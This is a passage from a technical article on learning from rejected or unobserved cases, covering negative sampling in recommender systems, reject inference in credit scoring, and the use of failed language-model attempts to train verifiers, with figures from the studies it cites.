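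Mixing types of negatives also gives some types much more influence than others. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, a negative pushes the model's score down with a force equal to the probability the model currently gives it. An unclicked item at 0.3 therefore has 300 times the effect of a random item at 0.001. In Tong and colleagues' measurements, shown-but-unclicked items produced adjustments about 18 times as large as random ones. They then compared each positive with the hard and easy negatives separately, so that the two groups no longer shared one total. The gains over a plain mixture were small, from 0.723 to 0.726 on unclicked items and from 0.987 to 0.990 on random ones.

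### Drawing negatives from every stage

The Chinese retailer JD has used discarded items from each stage of its system as training data for several years. In *Rethinking Large-scale Pre-ranking System*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2023) built the training data for JD's advertising system from every click, 40% of the ads that users saw and didn't click, 1% of those that passed pre-ranking but weren't shown, and 0.1% of those that pre-ranking removed. The falling rates keep the huge number of early discards from overwhelming the other examples.

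They trained an existing pre-ranking model, COLD, on shown ads alone and then on the wider data. With the wider data, the AUC on shown ads fell slightly, from 0.627 to 0.611, but the share of clicked ads that the model placed in its top ten rose from 39% to 50%. Comparing the two versions by AUC alone would therefore have favored the worse one, trained only on shown ads.

Song and colleagues warn that treating unshown items as negatives underestimates them, so they gave them a third class, alongside "clicked" and "shown but not clicked". This raised the top-ten figure further, to 54%. The problem partly remains, because the click score still estimates the chance that the system shows the ad and the user clicks it, which is π(x) p₁(x) again. An ad that the old system rarely showed therefore still starts at a disadvantage. In a 30-day live test, the full version raised the click rate by 4.7%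 and revenue per thousand displays by 5.6% over a much simpler older model, so part of the gain may come from the better network.

JD's later system for its shopping homepage allows for good items among the discards. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Cross-Stage Coordination Pre-ranking Model for Online Recommendation Systems*, combined shown items with four kinds of unshown ones:

- items that reached the ranking stage and went no further
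- items that pre-ranking removed
- items shown to other users in the same training batch
- random items from the catalogue

The first two are hard negatives, because retrieval had already selected them as relevant to the user, and some of them may be things the user would have bought. The other two are easy negatives.

The training loss compares the user's similarity to a clicked item with the user's similarity to each negative, on a scale from −1 to 1. It first subtracts 0.9 from the similarity scores of the clicked item and the hard negatives, but not from those of the easy negatives. A clicked item's original score must therefore be 0.9 higher than an easy negative's for the two to be equal after the subtraction, but it only has to match a hard negative's. This teaches the model to push random items far away from the user without pushing doubtful ones as far.

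In a week-long live test, purchases per user rose by 14.9% and clicks per user by 1.3%. Training the model to follow the ranking stage's order accounted for 7.1 percentage points of the rise in purchases and 0.6 of the rise in clicks, and the rest came from adding the unshown items to its click and purchase predictions. Zhao and colleagues also found that when each model could pick more than about 600 items, the light pre-ranking model picked more of the items that users went on to click than the heavy ranking model did. This gave them a reason not to trust the ranking stage too much, so they saved half of the highest-ranked items for training but only one in 200 of the lowest-ranked.

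### Popular items and the number of negatives

Drawing negatives uniformly from all items lets a model do well in training by recommending the same popular items to everyone. A few items attract most of the clicks, so most positives are popular and most negatives are obscure. Drawing negatives in proportion to how often the system has shown them removes this shortcut, but Virani and colleagues found that people engaged much less with the resulting recommendations.

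For account recommendations, Twitter compromised by drawing popular accounts more often as negatives, then giving each negative a weight of 0.5 + 0.5e^(−θ/t), where θ is the account's number of followers and t is a constant. With t at 2,500, a negative with 100 followers has a weight of 0.98 and one with 100,000 has a weight of 0.5. Raising t brought more popular accounts into the recommendations and improved both AUC and the wrong-language rate. The team stopped at about 2,500, which gave most of the gains, because its older rules already found the most popular accounts.

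*Towards Personalized and Semantic Retrieval* (2020) describes how JD's product search mixes two kinds of negatives, uniformly drawn items and items that other users in the batch clicked, with an adjustable share α for the uniform draws. The batch items take little extra computation because the model has already computed their representations, and popular items appear among them more often.

Huang and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how many negatives to use. If a model learns to rank one positive above n random negatives, about N/n items in a pool of N would still rank above that positive. Training with n negatives therefore roughly optimises the top N/n results. By this rule, a system that retrieves 1,000 items from a million would use about 1,000 negatives per positive. Twitter used 4,000 in one experiment, and its offline results generally improved as the number grew.

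That pattern depends on a huge pool. Rajpal and colleagues tested random negatives in a customer-support system at the software company Intuit, which has only nine products to recommend. PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks good cases at the top when they are scarce, was 0.507 without added negatives, 0.591 with two per positive, 0.517 with four and 0.559 with six. With only nine products, there is a fair chance that a customer would buy one they weren't offered. False labels may therefore explain why adding more than two negatives per positive didn't help further, though the uneven figures could also be noise.

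### Ranking the positive above the negative

The usual yes-or-no loss gives every negative the same target, zero. Virani and colleagues point out that this is false for a football fan who has never seen a Tweet about baseball or a Tweet about cooking. Neither may be worth showing, but the baseball one is closer. Their alternative is the triplet loss:

max(0, d(q, c⁺) − d(q, c⁻) + α)

Here d is the distance between two items in the model's representation, q is the user, c⁺ is a positive, c⁻ is a negative and α is a margin. The loss is zero once the negative is at least α farther from the user than the positive, and the negative then has no further effect. The baseball Tweet only has to rank below a Tweet the user liked, and the model can still place it above the cooking Tweet.

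Twitter compared the two losses for account recommendations and found that the triplet loss raised the AUC within each user by 17%, measured against accounts that people had seen but not followed. Combined with many random negatives and the popularity weights, the triplet loss raised engagement on the page that opens from a notification by 10.87% over the existing system, without fine-tuning.

A good item drawn as a negative still does some damage under this loss, because the model has to rank it below the positive. But the assumption that a negative is worse than something this user chose holds more often than the assumption that it is bad. The score no longer estimates a probability, though, so a lender who approves everyone above a 90% chance of repayment can't use this loss. Such a lender also needs to take care with the yes-or-no loss, because adding negatives lowers the predicted probabilities.

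### Good cases among the hard negatives

Searching for hard negatives tends to turn up false negatives, because an item that scores close to the positives may well be good. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) repeats a warning from the developers of PinSage, Pinterest's recommender, that the highest-scoring item is likely to be one the user would want. This may be why Facebook got better results with negatives ranked 101 to 500 than with those at the very top.

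Rajpal and colleagues measured the effect on a version of the Kuaishou data in which 5% of outcomes were positive. They made three quarters of the positives in the training data look like negatives. Among the negatives whose true outcomes they could check, 4.7% of those picked at random were really positives, compared with 6.9% of those picked because the current model scored them highest. The share reached 9.9% among the hardest 5% of candidates.

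Their own method finds combinations of features that rarely go with a good outcome in the observed data, and draws negatives from those combinations. With the positives hidden, it gave a PR-AUC of 0.134, against 0.094 for random negatives. With no positives hidden, random negatives did better, at 0.153 against 0.109. Screening out doubtful negatives also removes some informative ones, and in this test it helped only when the labels were unreliable.

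The best evidence that false negatives are harmful comes from text search, where a reader can check whether a discarded passage answers the question. Training sets for search usually mark one or two passages per question as relevant and treat similar-looking ones as hard negatives. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used two language models to check seven such sets. In the largest, MS MARCO, they found at least one false negative for 326,301 of 485,823 questions, or 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. Each question had about 25 negatives, and most affected questions across the sets had only one or two false ones, so the share of false labels was probably a few per cent.

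Correcting the false negatives still helped. Thakur and colleagues trained a search model on each version of the data and scored its top ten results on 16 test sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.508 with the original labels, 0.511 after they deleted the false negatives and 0.515 after they relabelled them as positives. Removing every affected question lowered it to 0.506. A larger model gained more from relabelling, improving from 0.504 to 0.518, but gained nothing from deleting the false negatives.

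Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, treat the uncertain cases separately. A language model copies out the part of each passage that answers the question, or marks the passage as having no answer, then ranks the extracts. The researchers relabel a supposed negative as positive if it answers the question better than the passage originally labelled positive. They remove supposed negatives that contain an answer but rank lower, and keep only passages with no answer as negatives. Combining relabelling and removal worked better than either alone.

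## Guessing the labels with the model's own scores

Nothing in a rejected loan application shows whether the applicant would have repaid, so a language model can't check it by reading it, as it can a discarded search passage. Many lenders therefore guess the outcomes by fitting a model to the accepted applicants and scoring the rejected ones with it. They turn the scores into pseudo-labels and fit a new model to everyone. The pseudo-labels come from the same model that the rejected applicants are supposed to correct, so it isn't obvious that the new model can be any better, and with one common method it is provably identical to the first.

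### Turning scores into labels

Suppose a bank's model gives a rejected applicant an 80% chance of repaying. Hard cutoff labelling compares that score with a threshold, say 50%, and adds the applicant to the training data as a good case, just like a customer who really repaid. This assumes that the model is right about rejected applicants and that the threshold is set correctly.

The threshold is easy to get wrong, because few accepted borrowers default. If the model predicts default rates of 5% to 40% for the rejected applicants, a 50% threshold labels them all "good", and they look safer than accepted applicants in the new training data. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues warn that in typical credit data most, and perhaps all, rejected applicants would be labeled "good" (*Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, 2021). Crook and Banasik instead set the threshold so that the predicted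 number of defaults among accepted applicants equals the actual number (*Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*).

Fuzzy augmentation keeps the uncertainty in the score. For example, the lender might add a rejected applicant twice, once as a good case with a weight of 0.8 and once as a bad case with a weight of 0.2. This method assumes that outcomes are missing at random.

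Parcelling allows for the possibility that rejected applicants default more often than accepted applicants with the same score, since the lender may have rejected them for reasons it didn't record. The lender groups all applicants into bands by score, measures the default rate among accepted applicants in each band, and multiplies it by a factor to estimate the rate among rejected applicants. If 20% of the accepted applicants in a band defaulted and the factor is 1.5, the lender labels a random 30% of the band's rejected applicants as bad.

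The modeller chooses the factor by judgement, and Ehrhardt and colleagues stress that a lender can neither estimate it from its records nor test it. The consumer-lending arm of the French bank Crédit Agricole commonly used 1.15 in every band. Even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain, because some applicants without a loan were accepted by the bank but took a better offer elsewhere, and they may be safer than the customers who stayed.

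Self-learning labels only the rejected applicants whose outcomes the model predicts most confidently, adds them to the training data, retrains the model and repeats. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* why this often goes wrong for lenders. The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, but lenders deliberately separate them when they accept or reject applicants. The model's early mistakes about rejected applicants then become training data for the next round.

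### Why the model's own guesses cancel out

Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. Let pᵢ be the predicted chance that applicant i repays, and yᵢ the outcome. Each applicant contributes (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ to the gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the weights. At the fitted weights, the contributions of the accepted applicants cancel out:

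Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ = 0

A rejected applicant j with a soft label qⱼ, which can be any number from 0 to 1, adds (qⱼ − pⱼ)xⱼ to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Fuzzy augmentation sets qⱼ to the fitted model's own prediction, so this term is zero at the fitted weights and the total gradient there is still zero. The log-likelihood of a logistic regression is concave, even with soft labels, so any point with a zero gradient is a maximum. Refitting therefore returns the lender's original weights.

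For the applicant with the 80% score, the copy labelled good pushes the score up with a force of 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16, and the copy labelled bad pushes it down with a force of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The two forces cancel, no matter how many rejected applicants the lender adds or how wrong the predictions for them are. Drawing a single label at random with an 80% chance of "good" gives the same result on average, plus some noise.

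Ehrhardt and colleagues proved this for fuzzy augmentation, whatever the lender's reasons for rejecting people and whether or not the model has the right form. They also proved it for Twins, a procedure in Crédit Agricole's internal guidelines. Twins fits one regression to repayment and another to the bank's decisions, then combines the two in a third, which gives the same scorecard as the first.

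The result also holds for models other than logistic regression. The usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes is lowest on a soft label when the prediction equals that label. The original model therefore has the lowest possible loss on the rejected applicants, and training gave it the lowest possible loss on the accepted ones, so no other model of the same type can have a lower total. Boosted trees and neural networks rarely train to the minimum, so refitting may change them a little, but the change doesn't reflect how rejected applicants would repay.

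Self-labelling can also make a poor model look better supported. In the news app, the log did not determine b and w_m, and plain gradient descent set both to −1.5 only because of its starting point. If the app adds thousands of foreign articles with the resulting scores as soft labels, the expanded training data determine both weights at −1.5, so these arbitrary values appear to be supported by a large dataset. Crook and Banasik point out a similar effect in lending, where guessed labels make the estimated weights seem more precise than they are.

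Hard labels do change the model, but unhelpfully, because they push its predictions towards 0 and 1. Labelling an applicant with an 80% score "good" pushes the score up by 0.2, and labelling one with a 30% score "bad" pushes it down by 0.3. In a simulation with 10,000 applicants and one feature, Ehrhardt and colleagues hid the outcomes of everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was below 30%. A model fitted to the remaining applicants nearly matched one fitted to all the outcomes. Refitting with hard labels made the curve too steep, and their paper shows that more data wouldn't fix it.

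With a single feature, a steeper curve doesn't change the order of applicants, so the problem wouldn't show up in AUC. But a lender that approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 90% would approve the wrong number of people.

### What can add information

Labelling only the confident cases keeps out many errors, but it also removes most of the effect. A rejected applicant scored at 98% and labelled "good" pushes the model by only 0.02. One scored at 60% pushes it by 0.4, but that label is wrong four times in ten even if the score is accurate.

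Confident labels matter more when a different model supplies them. If a logistic regression gives an applicant a 98% chance of repaying and a set of boosted trees gives the same person 70%, the label "good" is 0.3 above the trees' prediction, so training on it raises their score. This is most useful for applicants who look riskier than anyone the lender accepted, because logistic regression can continue a trend past the worst accepted borrowers and trees can't. The labels add that trend to the trees' training data, which improves the trees only if the trend really continues among people the lender has never accepted.

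The lender can also use its belief that rejected applicants are riskier than their scores suggest. A parcelling factor of 1.15 raises a predicted default rate of 20% to 23%, so the labels no longer cancel out and the refitted model predicts more defaults. This helps if the belief is right. Ehrhardt and colleagues tested the factor on simulated applicants whose rejection depended only on recorded features, so the right factor was 1. As the simulated lender became stricter, the model refitted with parcelling ranked applicants significantly worse than a model fitted to the accepted ones alone.

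Rejected applicants' features can also help without anyone assigning them labels in advance. Logistic regression predicts the outcome from the features but doesn't describe how common each combination of features is. A mixture model describes the features of good and bad applicants separately, so applicants without outcomes still help locate the two groups. In simulations where this description was correct, the mixture model did better than logistic regression once the lender rejected many applicants. On real loans the description is never quite correct. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2019), in *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring*, found that the mixture model did worse at every rejection rate they tried on two of Crédit Agricole's loan portfolios. In their 2021 tests it did worse when the lender rejected few people and looked promising when it rejected many.

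### Bias-aware self-learning

Kozodoi and colleagues combined a different labelling model, an assumption of higher risk and selective labelling in a method they call bias-aware self-learning. It works as follows:

1. The lender trains an isolation forest on the accepted applicants. This algorithm splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one case from the rest, and unusual cases need few. The lender drops the rejected applicants who are least like the accepted ones, because predictions for them are too unreliable. It also drops those most like the accepted ones, because they would add little except noise.
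2. It takes a random sample of the remaining rejected applicants and scores them with a logistic regression that has a penalty on large weights. It labels the safest few good and the riskiest few bad, taking more bad cases than good ones, and leaves everyone in between unlabelled.
3. It trains boosted trees on the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones together.
4. It estimates how well the trees would do on a held-out mixture of accepted and rejected applicants, using the team's own evaluation method, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops improving.

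The score limits for "safest" and "riskiest" stay fixed after the first round, so later cases must meet the same limits even as the easy cases run out. The team chose logistic regression for labelling partly because its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the boosted trees, which more often gave extreme scores. In tests on real loans, each step improved the results, and the filter in step 1 improved them most.

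Kozodoi and colleagues' filter uses an isolation forest only to decide whose labels a model could plausibly guess. An earlier method by Xia, published in 2019, used one to find applicants who were unusual among the rejected and labelled them good, on the theory that the lender had turned them away by accident. Kozodoi and colleagues object that being unusual for a rejected applicant doesn't imply anything about repayment.

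The method labels only a small, carefully chosen set of rejected applicants and does not aim to make the training data fully representative. In simulations, this improved the model, while labelling all rejected applicants added so much noise that the model got worse.

### The test on Monedo's loans

Most studies of reject inference can't check the guessed labels, but Kozodoi and colleagues could, because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have turned down. The training data covered another 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications. Monedo counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. In the training data, 39% of the accepted applications were bad, compared with 66% of the randomly approved ones.

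The team compared nine corrections with a model that ignored rejected applicants, and tested all ten on the random loans. The bad-loan column gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. The rank is averaged over four performance measures, and lower is better.

| Method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted | Average rank |
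|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% | 1.72 |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% | 3.83 |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% | 3.91 |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% | 4.03 |
| Ignoring rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% | 4.12 |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% | 4.84 |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% | 5.69 |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% | 8.53 |
| Bias-removing autoencoder | 0.730 | 30.6% | 8.77 |
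| Labelling all rejected applicants bad | 0.668 | 31.4% | 9.56 |

Reweighting, the Heckman model, bivariate probit and the autoencoder correct for selection without guessing labels. Only four of the nine corrections ranked above making no correction, and three of those were barely ahead.

Parcelling raised the AUC by 0.005 but slightly increased the share of bad loans. With 1,967 test loans, an AUC of about 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.01. Comparing two models on the same loans is more precise, but a difference of 0.005 could still easily be due to chance. Kozodoi and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times, using four training splits and 25 resamplings of the test loans, and found that their method's lead was statistically significant on three of the four measures, including AUC. Resampling the same 1,967 loans can't show how much the results would differ with another set of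 applicants, so the evidence for their method's gain of 0.018 is probably weaker than the tests suggest.

The last row shows that false labels can do a lot of damage even when most labels are true. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of accepted applicants and 66% of all applicants were bad, then 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have been bad. So at least about three quarters of the labels were probably right, but the AUC still fell from 0.798 to 0.668 because the labels mostly taught the model Monedo's past decisions.

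Hard cutoff and parcelling reached almost the same AUC, but parcelling had the better average rank. Kozodoi and colleagues credit its random labels with limiting the spread of errors. This fits the gradient argument, because random labels cancel out on average while hard labels push scores to the extremes.

With bias-aware self-learning, about 18 fewer of every 1,000 approved loans would be bad. Assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the money owed on each default, Kozodoi and colleagues estimated an extra profit of $2.97 per loan. They took the loan sizes and interest rates from statistics on American consumer loans rather than from Monedo's accounts. They published the final version in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2025, with an estimated gain of up to 2.07 cents for each dollar lent. They call correcting how models are evaluated much more promising than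 correcting how they are trained.

In the same team's simulated lending market, their method recovered about a quarter of the loss from selection, or 1.5 of the six percentage points. It worked best when the acceptance rate was below 20%, when 2% to 5% of accepted borrowers were bad, and when good and bad applicants were easy to tell apart, which made the guessed labels more accurate.

Monedo doesn't fit that description. It accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, and 39% of its accepted borrowers were bad, so the simulation would have predicted little or no gain. The most likely reason for the difference is that the real data had 2,409 features, since the gains shrank when there were fewer. The conditions from the simulation are a rough guide at best, and a lender can't rely on the 20% figure to decide whether to try the method.

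### The case against reject inference

Hand and Henley's influential 1993 paper "Can reject inference ever work?" argued against these methods. As Crook and Banasik summarise it, the argument depends on whether the new model has all the features the old one used. If it lacks one, accepted and rejected applicants who have the same values for the new model's features may repay at different rates, and guesses based on the accepted ones will be biased. If it has them all, outcomes are missing at random. The guesses are then sound, but the lender doesn't need them, because a logistic regression of the right form fitted to accepted applicants needs no correction.

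Ehrhardt and colleagues say that their conclusions cover logistic regression and similar models, and that decision trees can be biased even when outcomes are missing at random. Their theory therefore doesn't rule out the gain that Kozodoi and colleagues found with boosted trees.

The best early evidence comes from a British lender that accepted almost everyone who applied in a fixed period in 1997. This let Crook and Banasik treat some of these people as rejected and then check how they had actually behaved. They built an acceptance model from 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to sort 9,668 English and Welsh applicants into five equal groups, from best to worst. They then fitted logistic regressions to the best group alone, the best two, and so on, with and without hard cutoff labels for the rest. The table shows the share of all applicants, good and bad, that each model classified correctly.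 The last column shows the results for the model without guessed labels when its threshold was set to match the true number of defaults among all applicants.

| Applicants treated as accepted | Accepted only | With guessed labels for the rest | Accepted only, with the right threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 70.2% | 69.8% | 72.6% |
| Best two fifths | 70.6% | 70.2% | 72.8% |
| Best three fifths | 72.0% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
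| Best four fifths | 72.5% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Everyone | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.5% |

Guessed labels made almost no difference, and Crook and Banasik call the method "both useless and harmless". Even when the lender rejected four fifths of applicants, having everyone's real outcomes would have added only 3.5 percentage points, and 2.4 of those came from knowing the overall default rate and setting the threshold to match. For this lender, an accurate default rate for the rejected group would have helped more than guessing each rejected applicant's outcome.

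In the same comparison, AUC was 0.782 for the model fitted to the best fifth and 0.805 for the model fitted to everyone. Knowing the outcomes of all the rejected applicants therefore raised AUC by 0.023, only slightly more than the 0.018 that Kozodoi and colleagues gained at Monedo by guessing them. Either Monedo's rejected applicants were much more informative, or the Monedo result is partly luck. The British models were logistic regressions with a modest number of features, which is a reason to expect a larger gap at Monedo, but nobody knows the size of that gap because Monedo's other rejected applicants have no outcomes.

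Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, tested reweighting and a Heckman-type model, separately and together, on the same British data and again found negligible benefit. They add that methods that depend on the modeller's judgement, such as parcelling, are harder to assess, because a good result might come from the method or from a lucky choice of factor.

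Ehrhardt and colleagues tested the methods at Crédit Agricole on three sets of loans: about 200,000 from an electronics retailer, 30,000 from a sports retailer and 30,000 from the bank's website. Between 2% and 6% of the borrowers were classed as bad. The team imitated a stricter bank by raising the threshold of the existing scorecard, hid the outcomes of everyone below it and compared the methods on held-out loans. No method did significantly better across all three sets than logistic regression trained only on the accepted loans. The best method varied with the loans and with the share of outcomes hidden, which may be why earlier studies, which often used one set of loans and one rejection rate, reached opposite conclusions. Ehrhardt and colleagues advise lenders to train only on the loans they made, unless they have information about the rejected applicants or about how the bank made its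 decisions.

These tests probably understate what good guesses could do. Everyone the team treated as rejected had received a loan from Crédit Agricole, so the data still lacked the applicants the bank had turned away. The experiments also stopped when about half of the applicants were left, because by then there were too few defaults to fit the models. Many online lenders reject more than half of their applicants. The models used a few features, which the team had grouped into three to seven categories each, and this leaves few unexplored combinations for a model to get wrong.

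There is good evidence that guessing rejected applicants' labels won't help a bank that uses a simple logistic scorecard and accepts most of its applicants. The evidence that it helps a lender with boosted trees, thousands of features and a low acceptance rate comes mainly from one company.

### Confident inlier extrapolation

Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, propose a related method called confident inlier extrapolation. It trains one isolation forest on the accepted applicants who repaid and another on those who defaulted. A rejected applicant can be labeled good or bad only if the corresponding forest scores them as typical of that group. Among the applicants who meet this condition, the method labels those for whom a boosted-tree model's predictions are most confident. Each round, it adds about 1,000 people to the training data, with a fixed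 share of bad cases, and retrains.

Unlike bias-aware self-learning, this method keeps the rejected applicants who most resemble accepted ones, and it uses the same kind of model for labelling and final scoring. If the argument about confident labels is right, these additions should change the model's ranking very little, and the results are consistent with this. On LendingClub's loans from 2009 to 2012, the model that ignored rejected applicants had the highest AUC in most years, and the new method came within 1% of it.

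The new method did better on kickout, a measure that Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues introduced in 2019 for reject inference. To compute it, a lender first uses a model without reject inference to pick a fixed share of a group of past customers whose outcomes it knows. It then adds rejected applicants to the group and picks the same share with the corrected model. Kickout rises if the customers who lose their places in the second round were mostly bad and falls if they were mostly good. Ribeiro and Raimundo average it over every acceptance rate from 1% to 100%, and their method had the best average in most years.

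Among the methods they compared, a better kickout score usually went with a lower AUC. Within their own method, each round of added applicants also raised the average kickout and lowered the AUC, with the best compromise around rounds 10 to 20. In their main setup, they gave kickout ten times the weight of AUC when choosing which round to keep, so the trade-off partly came from their choice of weights.

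Neither measure establishes whether the method leads to better decisions about rejected applicants. Ribeiro and Raimundo calculated AUC on accepted applicants only, which favors a model that ignores rejected ones. Kickout counts the people who lose their places but not the outcomes of the rejected applicants who replace them, so a model could score well by replacing bad customers with worse ones. LendingClub also recorded only nine features for declined applicants, compared with 151 for funded ones, and the researchers filled many of the gaps with values from similar funded borrowers. This may make declined applicants look more like funded ones than they really are.

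Ribeiro and Raimundo's second test could have answered the question more directly. It used 307,507 loans from Home Credit, another consumer lender, and treated the riskier borrowers as rejected. These borrowers had all received loans, so their real outcomes were in the data, but Ribeiro and Raimundo didn't use those outcomes and again relied on kickout and AUC on the accepted group.

The Home Credit test also included a method called fuzzy augmentation, which came last on AUC. This version takes its weights from a model of the lender's past decisions instead of a model of repayment. An applicant with a 10% chance of acceptance counts as 0.1 of a good case and 0.9 of a bad one, even if similar applicants usually repay. These weights don't match the repayment model's own predictions, so the proof that refitting changes nothing doesn't apply. Refitting moves the model towards the lender's old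 decisions, much as labelling every rejected applicant bad would.

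## Taking the labels from another source

Guessed labels that match the model's own predictions leave it unchanged. Labels from another source will usually differ from the predictions and so change the model, though not always for the better. Suppose the news app's model scores an article at 0.95 for a reader who doesn't speak its language. An editor who knows which languages the reader speaks would label it close to 0, and training on that label would add information missing from the log. Another model trained on the same log might label it 0.82, which would also change the model but is still much too high.

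So it matters how much of a source's error comes from the same selection as the model's. Outcomes that anyone can look up don't depend on the operator's choices. Another lender's repayment records depend on that lender's choices, which probably resemble the first lender's. In a recommender, a heavier, later-stage model has learned from the same displayed items as the model it teaches. A language model adds knowledge from outside the log, but developers often fine-tune it on the log's clicks.

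### Rejected tokens that go on trading

The trading system in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* monitored newly launched tokens on the Solana blockchain, and its filters rejected most of them. A separate tracker recorded the price of each rejected token every ten minutes for up to 24 hours. Over nearly nine days in April 2026, the filters made 2,997 rejections involving 457 tokens, and 48.55% of the rejections have a matching price record.

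A note added in October 2026 attributes the missing half of the outcomes to the tracker, which started after 731 of the rejections had happened and followed only the latest rejection of each token. A missing outcome therefore doesn't mean that the token vanished. The gaps aren't random either, because the missing outcomes belong to tokens that the filters rejected repeatedly.

Kamat (2026), in *Outcome-Classified Precision Auditing of Filter Rules in Algorithmic DEX Trading*, sorted 2,402 rejections from a slightly longer period by what the price did next. In 418 cases the price fell by at least half, so the filter had avoided a loss. In 112 it at least doubled, which counted as a miss even if the price also halved. In 636 it did neither. The remaining 1,236 rejections had only one price reading each. The original version of the paper treated these as tokens that had died and counted them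 as successes for the filters, which raised the ratio of successes to misses from 3.7 to 14.8.

In October 2026, Kamat withdrew the higher figure, which was based on treating missing outcomes as bad ones. This is an easy mistake even in a project set up to observe outcomes. In 1,235 of the 1,236 cases, the filters had rejected the same token again about ten minutes later and the tracker had restarted its record.

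The 3.7 ratio isn't evidence that the filters work either, as Kamat also notes in the correction. Suppose a token's price starts at 1, moves in small steps and is as good a bet to buy as to sell. If h is the probability that the price halves before it doubles, then 0.5h + 2(1 − h) = 1, so h = 2/3. Filters that rejected such tokens at random would therefore have about two successes for every miss. The rest of the ratio could come from good filters or from new tokens generally losing value, and telling these apart would require price records for the tokens that the filters accepted.

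The labels are reliable about whether a token's price doubled, but less reliable about whether a trade would have made money, because buying the token would have moved its price and the order might not have gone through. Kamat used the labels to audit the filters, not to train a new model.

### Failed attempts that a test can mark

Language models produce a much larger supply of discarded cases with checkable outcomes. A developer asks a model for many solutions to the same problem, keeps the ones that work and throws the rest away. *FailForge* (2026) describes this as the usual practice in training coding agents. A program's tests or an answer key can check every attempt, so the failures have real labels too.

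Developers can use these failures to train a verifier, a selection model that scores attempts so that a system can pick the best one. In use, a verifier has to score many bad attempts. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a verifier for maths and coding trained on right and wrong solutions from a single language model. The team first removed every problem that automatic marking couldn't handle reliably, such as proofs, and ended up with 3,634 maths examples covering 628 questions.

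In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for agents that fix faults in real software. They collected attempts from several agents, ran the tests on each one, and trained a language model to read a whole attempt and answer YES or NO. An attempt's score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved 51.6% with a single attempt and 62.0% when the verifier picked from 32 attempts. A stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max, rose from 67.0% to 74.6%.

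The team also varied the mix of training data while keeping the total amount fixed. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the verifier's scores and the share of attempts that were correct. The first two measures use Flash's attempts.

| Successes to failures in training | AUC | Calibration error | Tasks solved, Flash | Tasks solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
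| 1 to 1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1 to 4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1 to 8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The mix had little effect on the number of tasks solved, where one percentage point is five tasks, but a large effect on calibration. Flash solves about half of its tasks, so a verifier trained on eight failures for every success probably scores attempts too low.

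Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes did worse when they had more attempts to choose from, because one bad attempt with a mistakenly high score is enough to spoil the choice. Twitter's retrieval model had the same problem with an enormous pool of Tweets. A verifier can also be good at picking the best attempt but score the others badly. Two of Shum and colleagues' verifiers were about equally good at picking the best attempt (gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points), but their AUCs differed by 0.095. When the team used each as the reward for training an agent, the one with the lower AUC made the training collapse.

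None of these runs left out the failed attempts. Comparing against a run that did would be pointless for this kind of verifier, because if every training attempt had passed its tests, the verifier could get every training example right by always answering YES.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, could make the comparison because their model can learn from successes alone. The model scores how far a robot in a video has got with its task. The team made bad examples from successful runs by playing part of a video backwards or pairing the video with the instruction for a different task. They then added real failures by pairing a failed run with a successful run of the same task and training the model to learn which was better. This meant that nobody had to decide how much progress a failed run had made. Similarly, a model trained with Twitter's triplet loss doesn't have to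 estimate how bad a baseball Tweet is.

These comparisons made the model better at telling good runs from poor ones even when all its training runs were successful, and adding real failures improved it further. The main reported gain in this ability, 32%, is relative to other teams' models, so only part of it can come from the failures.

The evidence is less favourable for models that have to produce solutions:

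- In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), a team gave models one solution to each of the same problems to imitate. Those that imitated passing solutions scored 3 points higher than those that imitated failing ones.
- *LEAF* (2026) describes robot models trained on runs marked "success" or "failure" and then asked for success. With the number of training steps held fixed, adding the failures cut the number of new tasks that one model solved within three tries from 7 of 31 to 2, and another's from 6 to 1.
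- In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), reinforcement learning from wrong answers alone worked for models that were already strong in a subject and gave weak ones no noticeable improvement.
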